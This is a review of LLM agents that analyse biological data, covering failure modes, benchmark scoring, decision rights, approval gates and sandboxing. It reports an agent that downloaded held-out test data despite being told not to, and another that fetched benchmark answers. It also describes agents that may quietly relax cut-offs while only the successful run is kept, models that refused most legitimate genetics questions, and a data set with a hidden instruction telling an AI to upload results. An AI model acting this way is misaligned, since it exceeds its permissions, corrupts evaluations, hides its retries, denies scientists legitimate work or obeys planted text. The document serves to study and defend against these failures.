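# Trustworthiness and biosafety of AI agents that analyse biological data and run experiments

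## How biological analysis agents work and where they can fail

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and revising its plan. Biologists now use these agents to analyse sequencing data, classify cells and search the literature, and a few laboratories let them plan and direct experiments. The user describes the task in ordinary language. The agent then picks the software, writes and runs the commands, and returns tables, figures and a written interpretation.

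*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) surveyed 109 of these and closely related systems. Most could plan an analysis and run tools. Fewer had an explicit step for checking whether a result was good enough to pass on, and only seven reached the top grade of validation, which requires a new experiment that tests something the agent proposed. An unsound analysis looks much like a sound one, so anyone who relies on an analysis needs to know roughly how the agent produced it.

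### The agent loop

A chatbot answers one prompt at a time. It may write a good script for a data set, but the user has to run it, notice any errors and paste them back.

A pipeline is a sequence of computations that turns raw biological data into results. A developer fixes the steps in advance, often with workflow software such as Nextflow or Snakemake, and the same steps run in the same order on every data set. This makes a pipeline easy to repeat, but it generally doesn't check whether the steps suit the question. Pham and Hy describe a pipeline's typical failure as correctly executing an inappropriate workflow.

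An agent chooses steps while the analysis is running. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes a loop of goal, plan, action, observation and revision that ends in an output. In many of these systems, the language model only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, for instance the name of a program with the files and settings to use. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the program and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes another request, sometimes after revising the plan. The harness also controls which files and tools the model can use, and it keeps the log. The full record of actions, tool outputs and messages in one run is called the trajectory.

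Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, describe an illustrative case in which an agent looks for disease-causing variants in the DNA of a child and both parents. Partway through, the program that matches DNA fragments to the human genome reports that an index file is in the wrong format. The agent diagnoses the problem, rebuilds the index and resumes. A pipeline without a branch for that error would have stopped and waited for a person. The drawback, according to the paper, is that an agent may pass over a borderline quality score that an experienced analyst would have investigated.

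Reviewers define "agent" differently. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, exclude any system that answers in a single turn or lacks a planning loop. Corpas and colleagues propose testing whether a system changes its strategy when an intermediate result is altered, for example by making a tool return an unexpected error. They also require an agent to work from a library of validated operations and not write code from scratch, which would exclude a general coding agent given a folder of sequencing files. The looser definition is safer for anyone who has to judge the results, because the coding agent runs the same loop with fewer constraints.

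The systems already in the literature do quite different jobs:

- Biomni handles general biomedical analysis. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, counts more than 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases in it.
- CASSIA assigns cell types in single-cell data, which record gene activity one cell at a time. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, describe how it splits the job among annotator, validator, scorer and reporter agents.
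- BRAD combines literature searches, databases and analysis software to look for biomarkers, the measurable signs of a disease.
- A system driven by the language model GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells. Robots at the company Ginkgo ran them, and the measured yields fed into the next round of designs.

### A running example

Take a study that compares gene activity in the blood of ten patients with that of ten healthy controls.

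A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds instructions, usually for making a protein. Nearly every cell in a person carries the same genes but uses only some of them at a time. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene is a rough measure of how active that gene is. RNA sequencing measures those amounts for thousands of genes at once. *A Guide to Basic RNA Sequencing Data Processing and Transcriptomic Analysis* (Shouib, Eitzen and Steenbergen, 2025) explains to beginners the standard steps for getting from raw data to a list of genes. Two further steps turn the list into a claim about biology.

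1. Sequencing reads. The laboratory extracts RNA from each blood sample, converts it to DNA and breaks it into fragments, and a machine determines the order of the letters in each fragment. For every person this gives a file of millions of short strings of letters. Each string is a read, and it comes with scores for how reliable its letters are.

2. Quality control. Software trims off stray sequence left over from the laboratory procedure and discards unreliable reads. The analyst also looks for samples that stand apart from the rest, since these may be contaminated or carry the wrong label.

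3. Counts per gene. An alignment program finds where in the human reference genome each read belongs. A second file, the annotation, lists where each gene starts and ends. Counting the reads that fall inside each gene gives a table with one row per gene (about 20,000, for genes that code for proteins) and one column per person. The genome sequence and the annotation are reference data, meaning shared material against which researchers compare samples. They come in versions. A gene's position can differ from one version of the genome, or genome build, to the next, so the two files have to match.

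4. A table of differing genes. For each gene, a statistical program compares the ten patients with the ten controls, after correcting for samples that simply produced more reads. It reports the size of the difference as roughly log₂(patient average ÷ control average), so that 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving. It also reports a p-value: the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. With 20,000 genes, a cut-off of 0.05 would let through about 1,000 genes by chance alone. The program therefore adjusts the p-values for the number of tests.

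5. Pathway enrichment. A list of several hundred gene names is hard to interpret. Databases group genes into pathways, which are sets of genes that contribute to one task, such as the defence against viruses. Enrichment analysis asks whether the list holds more members of a pathway than chance would put there. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 genes differ and a pathway has 100 members. Chance would place about 100 × 400 ÷ 20,000 = 2 of them on the list. If 8 turn up, the pathway may well be involved.

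6. A written conclusion. The analyst, or the agent, states what the numbers mean: for example, that the patients' blood cells show a raised antiviral response.

Published studies take much the same path. In *Fluoxetine disrupts cholesterol metabolism in endothelial cells via SREBP2 activation*, a study of an antidepressant's effect on the cells that line blood vessels, the researchers aligned reads to the GRCh38.p13 build of the human genome. They counted a gene as changed if its adjusted p-value was below 0.05 and its log₂ fold change was either above 0.5 (an increase of about 41%) or below −0.5. Other researchers might reasonably have required a doubling, which would have given the enrichment step a different list of genes. Getting from reads to a conclusion involves several choices like this one, and when the analysis is delegated to an agent, the agent may make all of them.

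Every step produces a file, such as the table of counts, which the next step takes as input. A mistake in the counts can therefore reach the conclusion without any program reporting an error.

### What reviewers worry about

*LLMAgent4Bio*, a preprint review of more than fifty biological agents, listed problems across fields: unstable reasoning, limited biological grounding, retrieval misalignment, and barriers to reproducibility and biosafety. Dip, Mallick, Shuvo and colleagues published the journal version, *Large language model agents for biological intelligence across genomics, proteomics, spatial biology, and biomedicine*, in *Briefings in Bioinformatics* in 2026. It covers more than sixty systems and lists the same problems, each of which could arise in the blood study.

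Unstable reasoning means that an agent can plan the same request differently on different runs. This probably does the most damage when the agent produces the table of differing genes. One run might correct for the participants' ages and another might not, so the two gene lists would differ even though the data are identical. Corpas and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that single-cell agents recommended tools inconsistently for identical queries.

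Retrieval misalignment occurs when an agent retrieves a source that resembles the query but does not fit the species, tissue, version or claim at issue. At the counting step, the agent might download an annotation file for an older genome build. In the written conclusion, it might cite a paper that studied the same gene in a different animal. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* concludes that retrieval from literature and databases may reduce unsupported answers but does not eliminate errors in the choice of sources or in how the model interprets them.

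Biological grounding is the degree to which an agent's claims rest on the data and on established biology instead of plausible wording. It is hardest to maintain at the enrichment step and in the conclusion, where the agent works mainly with gene names and pathway labels. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about almost any handful of immune genes. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* treats this reliance on names and labels as a structural limit because they cannot carry the detail of the measurements, such as faint signals in rare cell populations. This limit matters less in the blood study, where ordinary statistical software does the calculations on the full table of counts, but the agent may still claim more than the counts support.

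An analysis is reproducible if others can get the same result from the same data and recorded procedure, so the record has to cover every step. The antidepressant study, for example, gives a version number for each main program. If an agent swaps one program for another mid-run, it has to record the swap, or nobody can repeat the analysis. Pham and Hy note that a repeatable analysis can still use the wrong method.

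Biosafety becomes a concern only when someone acts on the agent's conclusion in a laboratory. For example, if the agent proposes to test the antiviral finding by infecting cells with a virus, and its protocol leaves out the step that inactivates the virus before the samples go to another room, a technician could fall ill.

Biosafety is the prevention of accidental harm from biological work, while biosecurity is the prevention of theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials and knowledge. EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, makes a similar distinction between exposure and unintentional release, and theft, misuse and intended release. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) applies biosecurity to equipment, information and technology as well as biological material, according to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity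 Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*. Including information matters because most of what an agent produces is information. An agent that writes flawless protocols may be good for biosafety and still pose a biosecurity problem if the person using it means harm.

### Three origins of failure

Ang and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from ordinary bioinformatics, the amplifying effect of autonomy, or mechanisms that only agents have. They do this because knowing the step at which an analysis went wrong is not enough to work out how to prevent the next mistake.

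Inherited failures existed before agents. One example is an unsuitable background set in the enrichment step, which the software accepts without an error. In the blood study, the calculation assumed that any of 20,000 genes could have appeared on the list. Suppose blood cells use only 10,000 of them at a detectable level, and that these include the whole pathway. Chance alone would then put 4 pathway genes on the list instead of 2, and the probability of finding 8 or more would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. With several hundred pathways under test, a 1-in-20 result is no evidence. Human analysts make this mistake too, and in either case it can be caught by checking which genes were used as the background.

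Autonomy lets such errors spread further and faster before anyone looks. Ang and colleagues single out automatic retries. Repairing a broken file path is maintenance, but changing a threshold, a genome build or a statistical model can change the finding. Suppose no gene in the blood study passes the adjusted cut-off, so the table is empty and the enrichment program fails. An agent that treats this as a technical fault might drop the adjustment and try again. It would then have roughly 1,000 genes, about as many as chance predicts, and a few of the several hundred pathways would probably look enriched. If the harness keeps only the successful run, the reader sees those pathways but does not learn that the first table was empty. A record of every retry would expose the problem.

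Other failures arise only from the way agents work. A model can process a limited amount of text at once, so early instructions may drop out during a long run, which Ang and colleagues call context loss. For example, a researcher might explain at the start that two of the ten patients had already begun treatment and should be left out. If a program crashes much later and the agent rebuilds the table of counts, it may include all ten. Comparing the agent's trajectory with the original request would reveal the two extra patients, but checking the final report for plausibility probably would not. Partly for this reason, Ang and colleagues want researchers to spell out an agent's decision rights and to report its work in THREAD-Bio, a proposed format that links each claim to the data and decisions behind it. They also describe outdated assumptions that return from an agent's stored memory, and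 teams of agents that agree because they share a model and its errors.

Ang and colleagues found that published studies differ too much in their tasks, data and definitions of error to support general rates for each category of failure. The categories also overlap. For example, analysts chose the wrong genome build long before agents existed, but an agent can carry that error through alignment, annotation, figures and a draft manuscript before anyone reviews it.

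## Choosing an agent from its benchmark scores

Without general error rates, a laboratory choosing an agent usually starts from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The same model can do well on one benchmark and very badly on another. In *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 80 of 104 exercises (77%) from a website that teaches bioinformatics. It passed only 4.9% of the agent problems in *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026). The exercises are short and have one exact answer, such as a number or a DNA sequence, while the GeneBench-Pro problems start from messy data and leave the agent to choose the method.

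### How a benchmark marks an answer

In a typical task, the agent receives data files, a question and a workspace with software. It works alone and hands in an answer, which a script or another language model compares with a reference. The benchmark's developer has to decide what the reference should be. The blood study could become a benchmark task in four ways.

One way to set a benchmark's reference answer is to use the original researchers' conclusion, for instance that the patients show a raised antiviral response. Such tasks are fairly easy to collect and the data are real. But the researchers chose a cut-off, a filter and a statistical model, and an agent that makes other reasonable choices may get a different answer. Li and Ho argue that this becomes more likely as the analysis gets longer. Suppose that at each step there is a 20% chance that an equally good choice leads away from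 the reference. An agent that makes no mistakes would then match the reference 0.8³ = 51% of the time after three steps and 0.8⁶ = 26% after six. An agent can also be marked correct without a sound analysis if it guesses a yes-or-no conclusion or recalls it from the published paper.

The developer can avoid relying on another analyst's judgement by using data with a property known in advance, such as simulated data. If the developer doubles the activity of 200 genes in half of the simulated samples, the correct table contains those 200 genes. However, a simulation includes only the complications its designer thought to add. An agent may also reach the right number by a faulty method.

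A third method compares artifacts, the files that each step produces. The developer runs a reference script on the blood data and checks the agent's table of counts or differing genes against the script's. This can show where the two analyses diverge, but it treats the script's output as correct. If the agent discards one more doubtful sample than the script, every later file will differ, even if the decision was sensible.

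Finally, the developer can judge the process. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of BLADE, which checks whether a model takes similar analysis steps to a human scientist. Judging the process can catch a lucky answer, but it can also reward a good plan that the agent carries out badly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, found no significant correlation between the quality of an agent's plan and the quality of the finished task. One agent, built on the model DeepSeek-R1, matched the best models on planning but had a 66% lower success rate.

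### BixBench: better models and better questions

BixBench shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (*Announcing BixBench*, 2025) collected 53 real analyses from bioinformaticians, each with a hypothesis, the input data and the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, drafted questions from each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them, leaving 296. An agent has to analyse the data and answer each question in its own words or with a number.

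In March 2025, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly, and the same agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 9%. The models also did badly on a multiple-choice version, so strict marking of free-form answers does not explain the low scores. When "insufficient information" was one of the options, both scored worse than random guessing. Without that option, they scored slightly better than random, about as well as when they answered from memory with no analysis. Taking the majority answer from ten runs did not help.

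Some of the questions were faulty, however. A question drafted from one analyst's code can depend on a threshold or filter that appears only in the code, so an agent given only the question has to guess it. K-Dense, which develops an analysis agent, reports that some questions were underspecified, some marking depended on the choice of method, and some answer keys were wrong. The company Phylo produced a cleaned subset, *BixBench-Verified-50*, which according to its dataset card has 50 questions from 33 of the original analyses. Phylo removed some problematic questions, reworded others and corrected some expected answers.

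Scores on the cleaned subset are far higher. K-Dense's agent answered 45 of the 50 questions correctly. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92% for the company's agent, Axon, and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate good agents. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports 44 correct answers for GPT-5.4, 42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 49 for GPT-5.5. All three models had "skills", which are packages of instructions for scientific tools, but only GPT-5.5 had web access and a second skill library.

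GPT-5.5 got only one question wrong, and arguably not through an error of analysis. The question was about how strongly cancer cells depend on particular genes. In the data file, a lower score means a stronger dependence. The agent correctly calculated correlations from the scores as they stood, but the expected answer required reversing the sign.

A score from between those two dates helps show how much of the rise from 17% to 98% came from better models. Machine Herald (2026) reported in April that GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI tuned for biology, had a pass rate of 75.1% on BixBench itself. If the questions and marking were the same as in 2025, at most a quarter of the questions could have been impossible to answer as written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 83%, so at least 58 percentage points of its shortfall were failures of the agent, which later agents overcame. Some of that gain may have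 come from models memorising the questions, which had been public for a year.

The remaining 23 points are harder to divide among their causes, which include repaired questions, a different model, extra skills and web access. The two agents without web access mostly failed where they lacked a pathway database, an organism's annotation or a specialised program, and these depend more on the harness than on the model. To measure the effect of the repairs alone, someone would have to run the same agent, with the same harness, on both versions of the questions.

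### GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro

Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, built their benchmarks on simulated data to avoid the trouble with BixBench's answer key. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) described the first version in April. It has 103 problems, mostly in genetics, each with data files, a short description and a quantity to estimate. Each problem contains between 3 and 13 decision points (median 6), where a plausible wrong choice changes the final answer. Li and Ho ran analyses with such wrong choices to confirm that they gave clearly different results, and checked that small differences in a quality threshold did not matter. An answer passes only if the final numbers fall within a set tolerance.

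GeneBench-Pro followed in June with 129 problems. One concerns an invented genetic disease that a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. A person of African ancestry has tested negative as a carrier. The agent has to estimate the chance that this person is a carrier despite the test, and then the chance that their child with a partner from a given list would have the disease. It receives five tables and no instructions about method.

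The naive calculation goes wrong in at least three places, and an agent that misses any one of these three fails. Some test signals look like a missing piece of the gene but come from similar DNA elsewhere, so an agent that accepts them counts too many carriers. The test detects one real deletion less often in people of African ancestry, and a single average detection rate does not show this. Only some of the potential partners have test results, so the agent must not treat the tested partners as typical of the whole list. The person's correct remaining risk of being a carrier is 3.96%. The risk for a child is 3.96% times the share of carriers among the partners (about 28%) times the ¼ chance that a child of two carriers inherits both faulty copies, which comes to 0.28%.

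The best scores for several models on the two versions were:

| Model | GeneBench | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 28.7% |

The three GPT models in both columns scored about half as high on GeneBench-Pro as they had on the earlier version two months before, although GeneBench-Pro gave agents more software. Li and Ho had redesigned 54 of the old problems to make them harder, dropped three and added 29. Changes to the questions in BixBench-Verified-50, by contrast, probably raised scores. Comparing agents' scores therefore means little unless the agents were tested on the same version of a benchmark.

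Among the other models tested on GeneBench-Pro, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a pass rate of 8.1%. The Chinese models GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro had pass rates between 2.4% and 4.6%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 had 1.5%. According to Li and Ho, models often noticed a warning sign in the data but did not change the analysis accordingly. An outside reviewer quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) similarly said that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data, such as swapped ancestry labels.

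Simulation did not guarantee a correct answer key. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, two of which were dropped because of fatal flaws. In another, the reference solution was described as using a standard method for estimating genetic correlation but implemented it incorrectly, so an agent that used the method properly could have failed. Li and Ho corrected the faults they learned of, but 47 of the final problems had no outside review. OpenAI also built the benchmark itself, and its own models lead on it. It used those models to find easy problems and make them harder, which should, if anything, put them at a disadvantage, and it gave 50 unpublished problems to the testing firm Artificial Analysis so that others can check the results.

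In June, OpenAI thought GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of 2026. Progress since then has been slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 37.1% for the newer model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 28.7%, so two published scores for nominally the same model differ by 3.6 points.

The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions. Such refusals matter a great deal to a geneticist with legitimate work, but readers can't see them in a ranking that omits the models. A laboratory can test for them in an afternoon by sending the models a few of its ordinary requests.

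### The single-cell benchmark and the role of the harness

Most published scores are listed under a model's name, but a laboratory uses a model inside a harness. Liu and colleagues tested models and harnesses together on 50 single-cell analysis tasks, such as labelling cell types and removing differences between batches, and wrote a reference script for each task. They ran eight models in three agent frameworks, which are ready-made designs for the agent loop. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-max, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok3-beta. In ReAct, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, while LangGraph and AutoGen divide the work among several agents.

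The total score combined 17 measures of the plan, code, information retrieval, efficiency and final output. Grok3-beta in the ReAct framework scored highest. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use now, but the results still show that a model's performance can depend on its framework. DeepSeek-V3 worked in the other two frameworks but failed completely in ReAct, because it did not call tools in the way ReAct required and ReAct treated the task as finished. ReAct also needed two to three times as many rounds of interaction as the other frameworks, though it retrieved relevant information more accurately.

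Even the best combinations scored only about 0.4 for agreement with the reference outputs, where 1 is full agreement. Liu and colleagues traced several mismatches to coding errors, such as a wrong setting for the column that holds the cell labels. Others came from different settings for filtering out poor-quality cells, which changed the size of the output. A biologist might accept some of those settings, so 0.4 probably understates how many of the analyses were usable.

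A vendor may also quote scores from CompBioBench or BiomniBench. Li and Ho group CompBioBench with BixBench as more realistic than a quiz but still narrow in scope, and they regard such benchmarks as increasingly saturated. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* counts BiomniBench among the serious tests of life-science work. For either benchmark, the buyer should ask who wrote the reference answers, whether anyone outside checked them, and which harness produced the score.

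### How much of a lead is luck

A benchmark samples only a few of the questions that it could have asked. Take K-Dense's 45 correct answers out of 50. The observed rate is p = 0.9 and the number of questions is n = 50. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.042.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, or 8 points, so it runs from 82% to 98%. When a score is near the maximum, this formula gives an interval that is slightly too high. The Wilson interval corrects for that and runs from 79% to 96%. With either interval, the agent's true error rate could be one question in six or one in twenty.

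The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. But the 50 questions come from only 33 analyses, so an agent that misreads one file can get two or three answers wrong. If an agent always got the questions from the same analysis either all right or all wrong, the benchmark would in effect have about 33 questions, and the margin would be around 10 points.

When two agents answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare them. If the agents are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. Suppose one agent leads by four questions. The evidence for the leader is strongest if the agents differ on only those four, but chance would still produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%. With six questions, the probability falls to about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of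 fewer than six questions (12 percentage points) on BixBench-Verified-50 is not evidence that one agent is better. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is below this threshold.

GPT-5.5's lead of seven over Claude Opus 4.7 passes this test. But GPT-5.5 also had web access and more skills, so the lead can be credited only to the whole set-up, not to the model itself. GPT-6 Astra's score of 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro has a margin of error of up to 8 points either side, so its lead of about 5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is also uncertain.

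### Matching the benchmark to the job

A high score on a general science benchmark is a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular kind of biological analysis. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro, up from 32.3%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, which would be about 74%. The newer model also set a new high on the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. These results are good reasons to shortlist the model, but they don't show that it can do a difficult genetic analysis unsupervised.

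Task length is probably the first thing to compare. BixBench-Verified-50 is a reasonable guide for jobs that involve answering a specific question from a clean table, and most leading agents should manage these. GeneBench-Pro is a closer match for jobs that go from raw data to a decision. Its reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours.

The type of data also matters. A laboratory that works with single cells learns little from even a very good benchmark if it is mostly population genetics. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which covers routine laboratory measurements with 100 tasks on raw experimental data.

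The choice of benchmark also depends on how much freedom the agent will have. If the laboratory prescribes the method, it needs an agent that follows instructions and writes working code, and a comparison of artifacts tests that well. If the agent will choose its own method, the laboratory needs a test in which the wrong methods give wrong answers. The settings used in the test should also match those the laboratory will use. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of GeneBench-Pro with its reasoning switched off and 28.7% at the maximum level, so a laboratory that reduces reasoning to save money should not expect the performance measured at the maximum level.

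Benchmarks can narrow the choice to two or three agents. To choose among them, the laboratory should test each one on a problem of its own that it has already solved. The problem could come from a finished but unpublished study whose main result has been confirmed by a second method. Because the study is unpublished, the answer is unlikely to be in the model's training data or to turn up in a web search.

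A group can also test agents by planting a known result in its own data. For example, a group that studies blood could take twenty old samples from healthy people, split them at random into two sets of ten, and double the counts of 200 fairly active genes in one set. A competent agent should report most of those genes and few others. If the group's real samples usually come from two sequencing runs, the test samples should too, with the runs divided unevenly between the sets so that the agent has to notice and correct for differences between runs. The group should test each candidate with the same model version, harness, reasoning level and software that it would have in use.

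OpenAI puts the computing cost of running an agent on a GeneBench-Pro problem at several dollars, so most of the expense of a test lies in preparing problems with reliable answers. It is worth preparing more than one, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of solving even ten independent problems in a row.

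## Setting the agent's permissions and recording its work

After choosing an agent, a laboratory must decide which decisions to let it make. In the blood study, somebody has to pick the genome build, decide whether to drop a doubtful sample, set the cut-off for counting a gene as changed, and word the conclusion. An agent can do all of this. Whether the laboratory should let it act alone depends on how much harm a bad choice would cause and how likely anyone is to notice.

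### Dividing up the decisions

Ang and colleagues argue that a single autonomy score cannot describe an agent, because two agents with the same score may control different parts of an analysis. They propose a decision-rights profile of the agent's authority in seven domains: data, methods, parameters, statistics, execution, interpretation and reporting. In each domain, the agent may have no authority, only recommend, act after a person approves, act alone within a set policy, or act without limits. The labels "unclear" and "not reported" cover published systems whose authority a reader cannot work out. Papers commonly state that an agent runs programs and writes up the results, but state less consistently whether it may choose the samples, settings or statistical model.

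Three modifiers help to set the level for a particular action. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action without losing the record or spoiling later steps. Scientific consequence is how far an error would change the study. Data sensitivity is whether the action involves public data, restricted research data or material that could identify a patient. For the blood study, a cautious group might fill in the profile like this:

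| Domain | Example decision | Agent's authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leave out a sample that fails quality control | Act after approval | Changes who is in the study |
| Methods | Switch to another genome build | Act after approval | Affects every later file |
| Parameters | Trim unreliable ends off reads | Act alone within set limits | Small effect, easy to redo |
| Statistics | Correct for the participants' ages | Recommend only | Can change which genes differ |
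| Execution | Restart a crashed program on a copy of the data | Act alone within set limits | Easy to undo |
| Interpretation | Attribute the result to an antiviral response | Recommend only | Readers may act on it |
| Reporting | Send a draft outside the group | Act after approval | Impossible to take back |

A full profile would have several decisions in each domain, at different levels. For example, trimming and the cut-off for counting a gene as changed are both parameters, but the cut-off deserves more caution. The caution needed also depends on the circumstances. An agent can safely try five cut-offs if it works on a copy, keeps all five gene lists and labels them as exploratory. If it keeps only the list with the neatest pathway, it has made a scientific decision that nobody authorised.

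### Retries and approval gates

Agents save time partly by fixing errors on their own, so the group also has to decide which fixes need permission. Correcting a file path is harmless because the same program still processes the same reads with the same settings.

An agent weakens the evidence if it relaxes a cut-off to give the enrichment program enough genes to run. With the most common adjustment, a cut-off of 0.05 limits false alarms to about 5% of the listed genes on average, while 0.2 allows about 20%.

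Some changes that look like technical repairs can alter the scientific result. For example, the annotation file may label a chromosome "chr1" where the file of aligned reads has "1", so the counting program finds no matches. Renaming the chromosomes is harmless if both files use the same genome build. If they don't, renaming removes the only warning of the mismatch, and the program counts reads in the wrong places. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may mix two builds, GRCh37 and GRCh38, when it chains tools with different defaults, and that the output can still pass a format check.

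A harness can catch much of this automatically by comparing each retry with the failed attempt and stopping the agent if the contents of the input or reference files, the program version or the settings have changed. It would allow a retry that only corrects a file path, because the file itself is the same, but would stop one that uses a file with renamed chromosomes so that a person can check the genome builds.

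An approval gate is a point where the agent stops until a named person accepts the decision. Ang and colleagues consider a gate most appropriate when an action changes the study population, the main quantity under study, the genome build or the statistical model. They would also have one before anyone gives a result a causal or clinical meaning or releases sensitive information. The record should identify the decision, the reviewer, the evidence the reviewer saw, the conditions for approval and any later override.

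In the blood study, the most useful point to require a reviewer's approval is probably after quality control and before the agent aligns and counts the reads. The reviewer can then see which samples look doubtful, but nobody yet knows which genes differ, so the results can't influence the choice of samples. The reviewer fixes the list of participants, the genome build, the statistical model and the cut-offs, and the agent needs approval again to change any of them. Another approval should be required before the group shares the conclusion outside, when someone who knows the biology compares its wording with the evidence.

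Gates take time, and a reviewer who gets dozens of trivial requests a day will probably start approving them unread. Experts can also approve a familiar method that doesn't suit the data. Ang and colleagues therefore want groups to evaluate the gates by recording how many errors they catch, how often reviewers disagree or override a decision, and how long reviews take. A gate that creates a lot of work without catching errors may need simplifying.

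*Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva et al., 2026) describes a platform built around such limits. The language model suggests tools and settings, and the user decides whether to run them. If a required setting is missing, the agent stops and asks the user instead of guessing. The researchers tested PoSyMed with 20 tools, ten workflows and 120 questions. The tools and workflows ran as intended, and the agent's final answers scored well, although it sometimes skipped steps they had expected. They did not compare it with a less restricted agent, so it is unclear how many errors are prevented by making the agent stop and ask.

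### Limiting what the agent can reach

Telling an agent not to access data does not prevent it from doing so. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) told their research agent to avoid the test data for a protein-prediction task, which they were holding back to evaluate its predictions. The agent downloaded the data anyway. A separate agent with access to the full record of the work traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored an earlier saved state, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system files and resumed the work. Later audits found no further access. Kosmos, a rival system, had also fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet, so the researchers had to exclude it from the comparison.

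Prohibitions are therefore more dependable in the harness, since the model can act only through it. The usual method is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run programs without affecting the rest of the machine. In *Agentomics*, Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026) run an agent that builds prediction models inside a container, which packages software with everything it needs and isolates it. The agent can run any command and install software in the container, but it can only read folders outside it. It never sees the test data, and ordinary code calculates the final scores, so the model can't invent them. These measures protect the computer and the scores, but they don't stop the agent from choosing a poor method.

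For the blood study, the original reads should be read-only, and the agent should write its results to a separate folder. Then a mistake in one step wastes some computing time but doesn't destroy any data.

An agent with unrestricted network access can fetch current documentation and databases, but it can also send data out or look up the answer it is supposed to work out. An agent without access may rely on outdated knowledge. A laboratory can avoid much of this trade-off by downloading the reference files in advance and allowing connections only to a short list of addresses.

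Patient data need more protection than a sandbox alone provides. RNA reads contain genetic variants that can identify a person. If the model runs on a company's servers, the harness sends the output of each command there, so an agent that prints the first few rows of a clinical table to check the column names also sends those rows to the company. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids this. PoSyMed's developers run gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on servers they control. But Ang and colleagues point out that running a model locally does not by itself limit which files the agent can open or secure the software it installs.

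Another option is to give the agent no access to the records. Süwer and colleagues point to OpenSAFELY, a platform for health records in England's National Health Service, which runs researchers' code inside the protected environment where the data are stored. DataSHIELD, a similar system, also restricts which functions an analysis can use. An agent could write its code against a made-up table with the same columns, and the platform could then run that code on the real table.

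Files can also mislead an agent, because a model receives their text in the same form as the user's instructions and may not distinguish the two. Ang and colleagues warn of instructions hidden in software repositories and in metadata, the descriptions that accompany a data set. For instance, a downloaded data set might contain an instruction for any AI system to upload the results to a certain address. PoSyMed screens for such text before the agent plans its work, but a screen can miss some of it. An agent with no route to that address can't upload the results even if the screen misses the instruction. An instruction to use a different normalisation method is harder to block, because the agent can legitimately change methods, so the approval gate for methods is the better defence in that case.

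### Why a later run may give a different result

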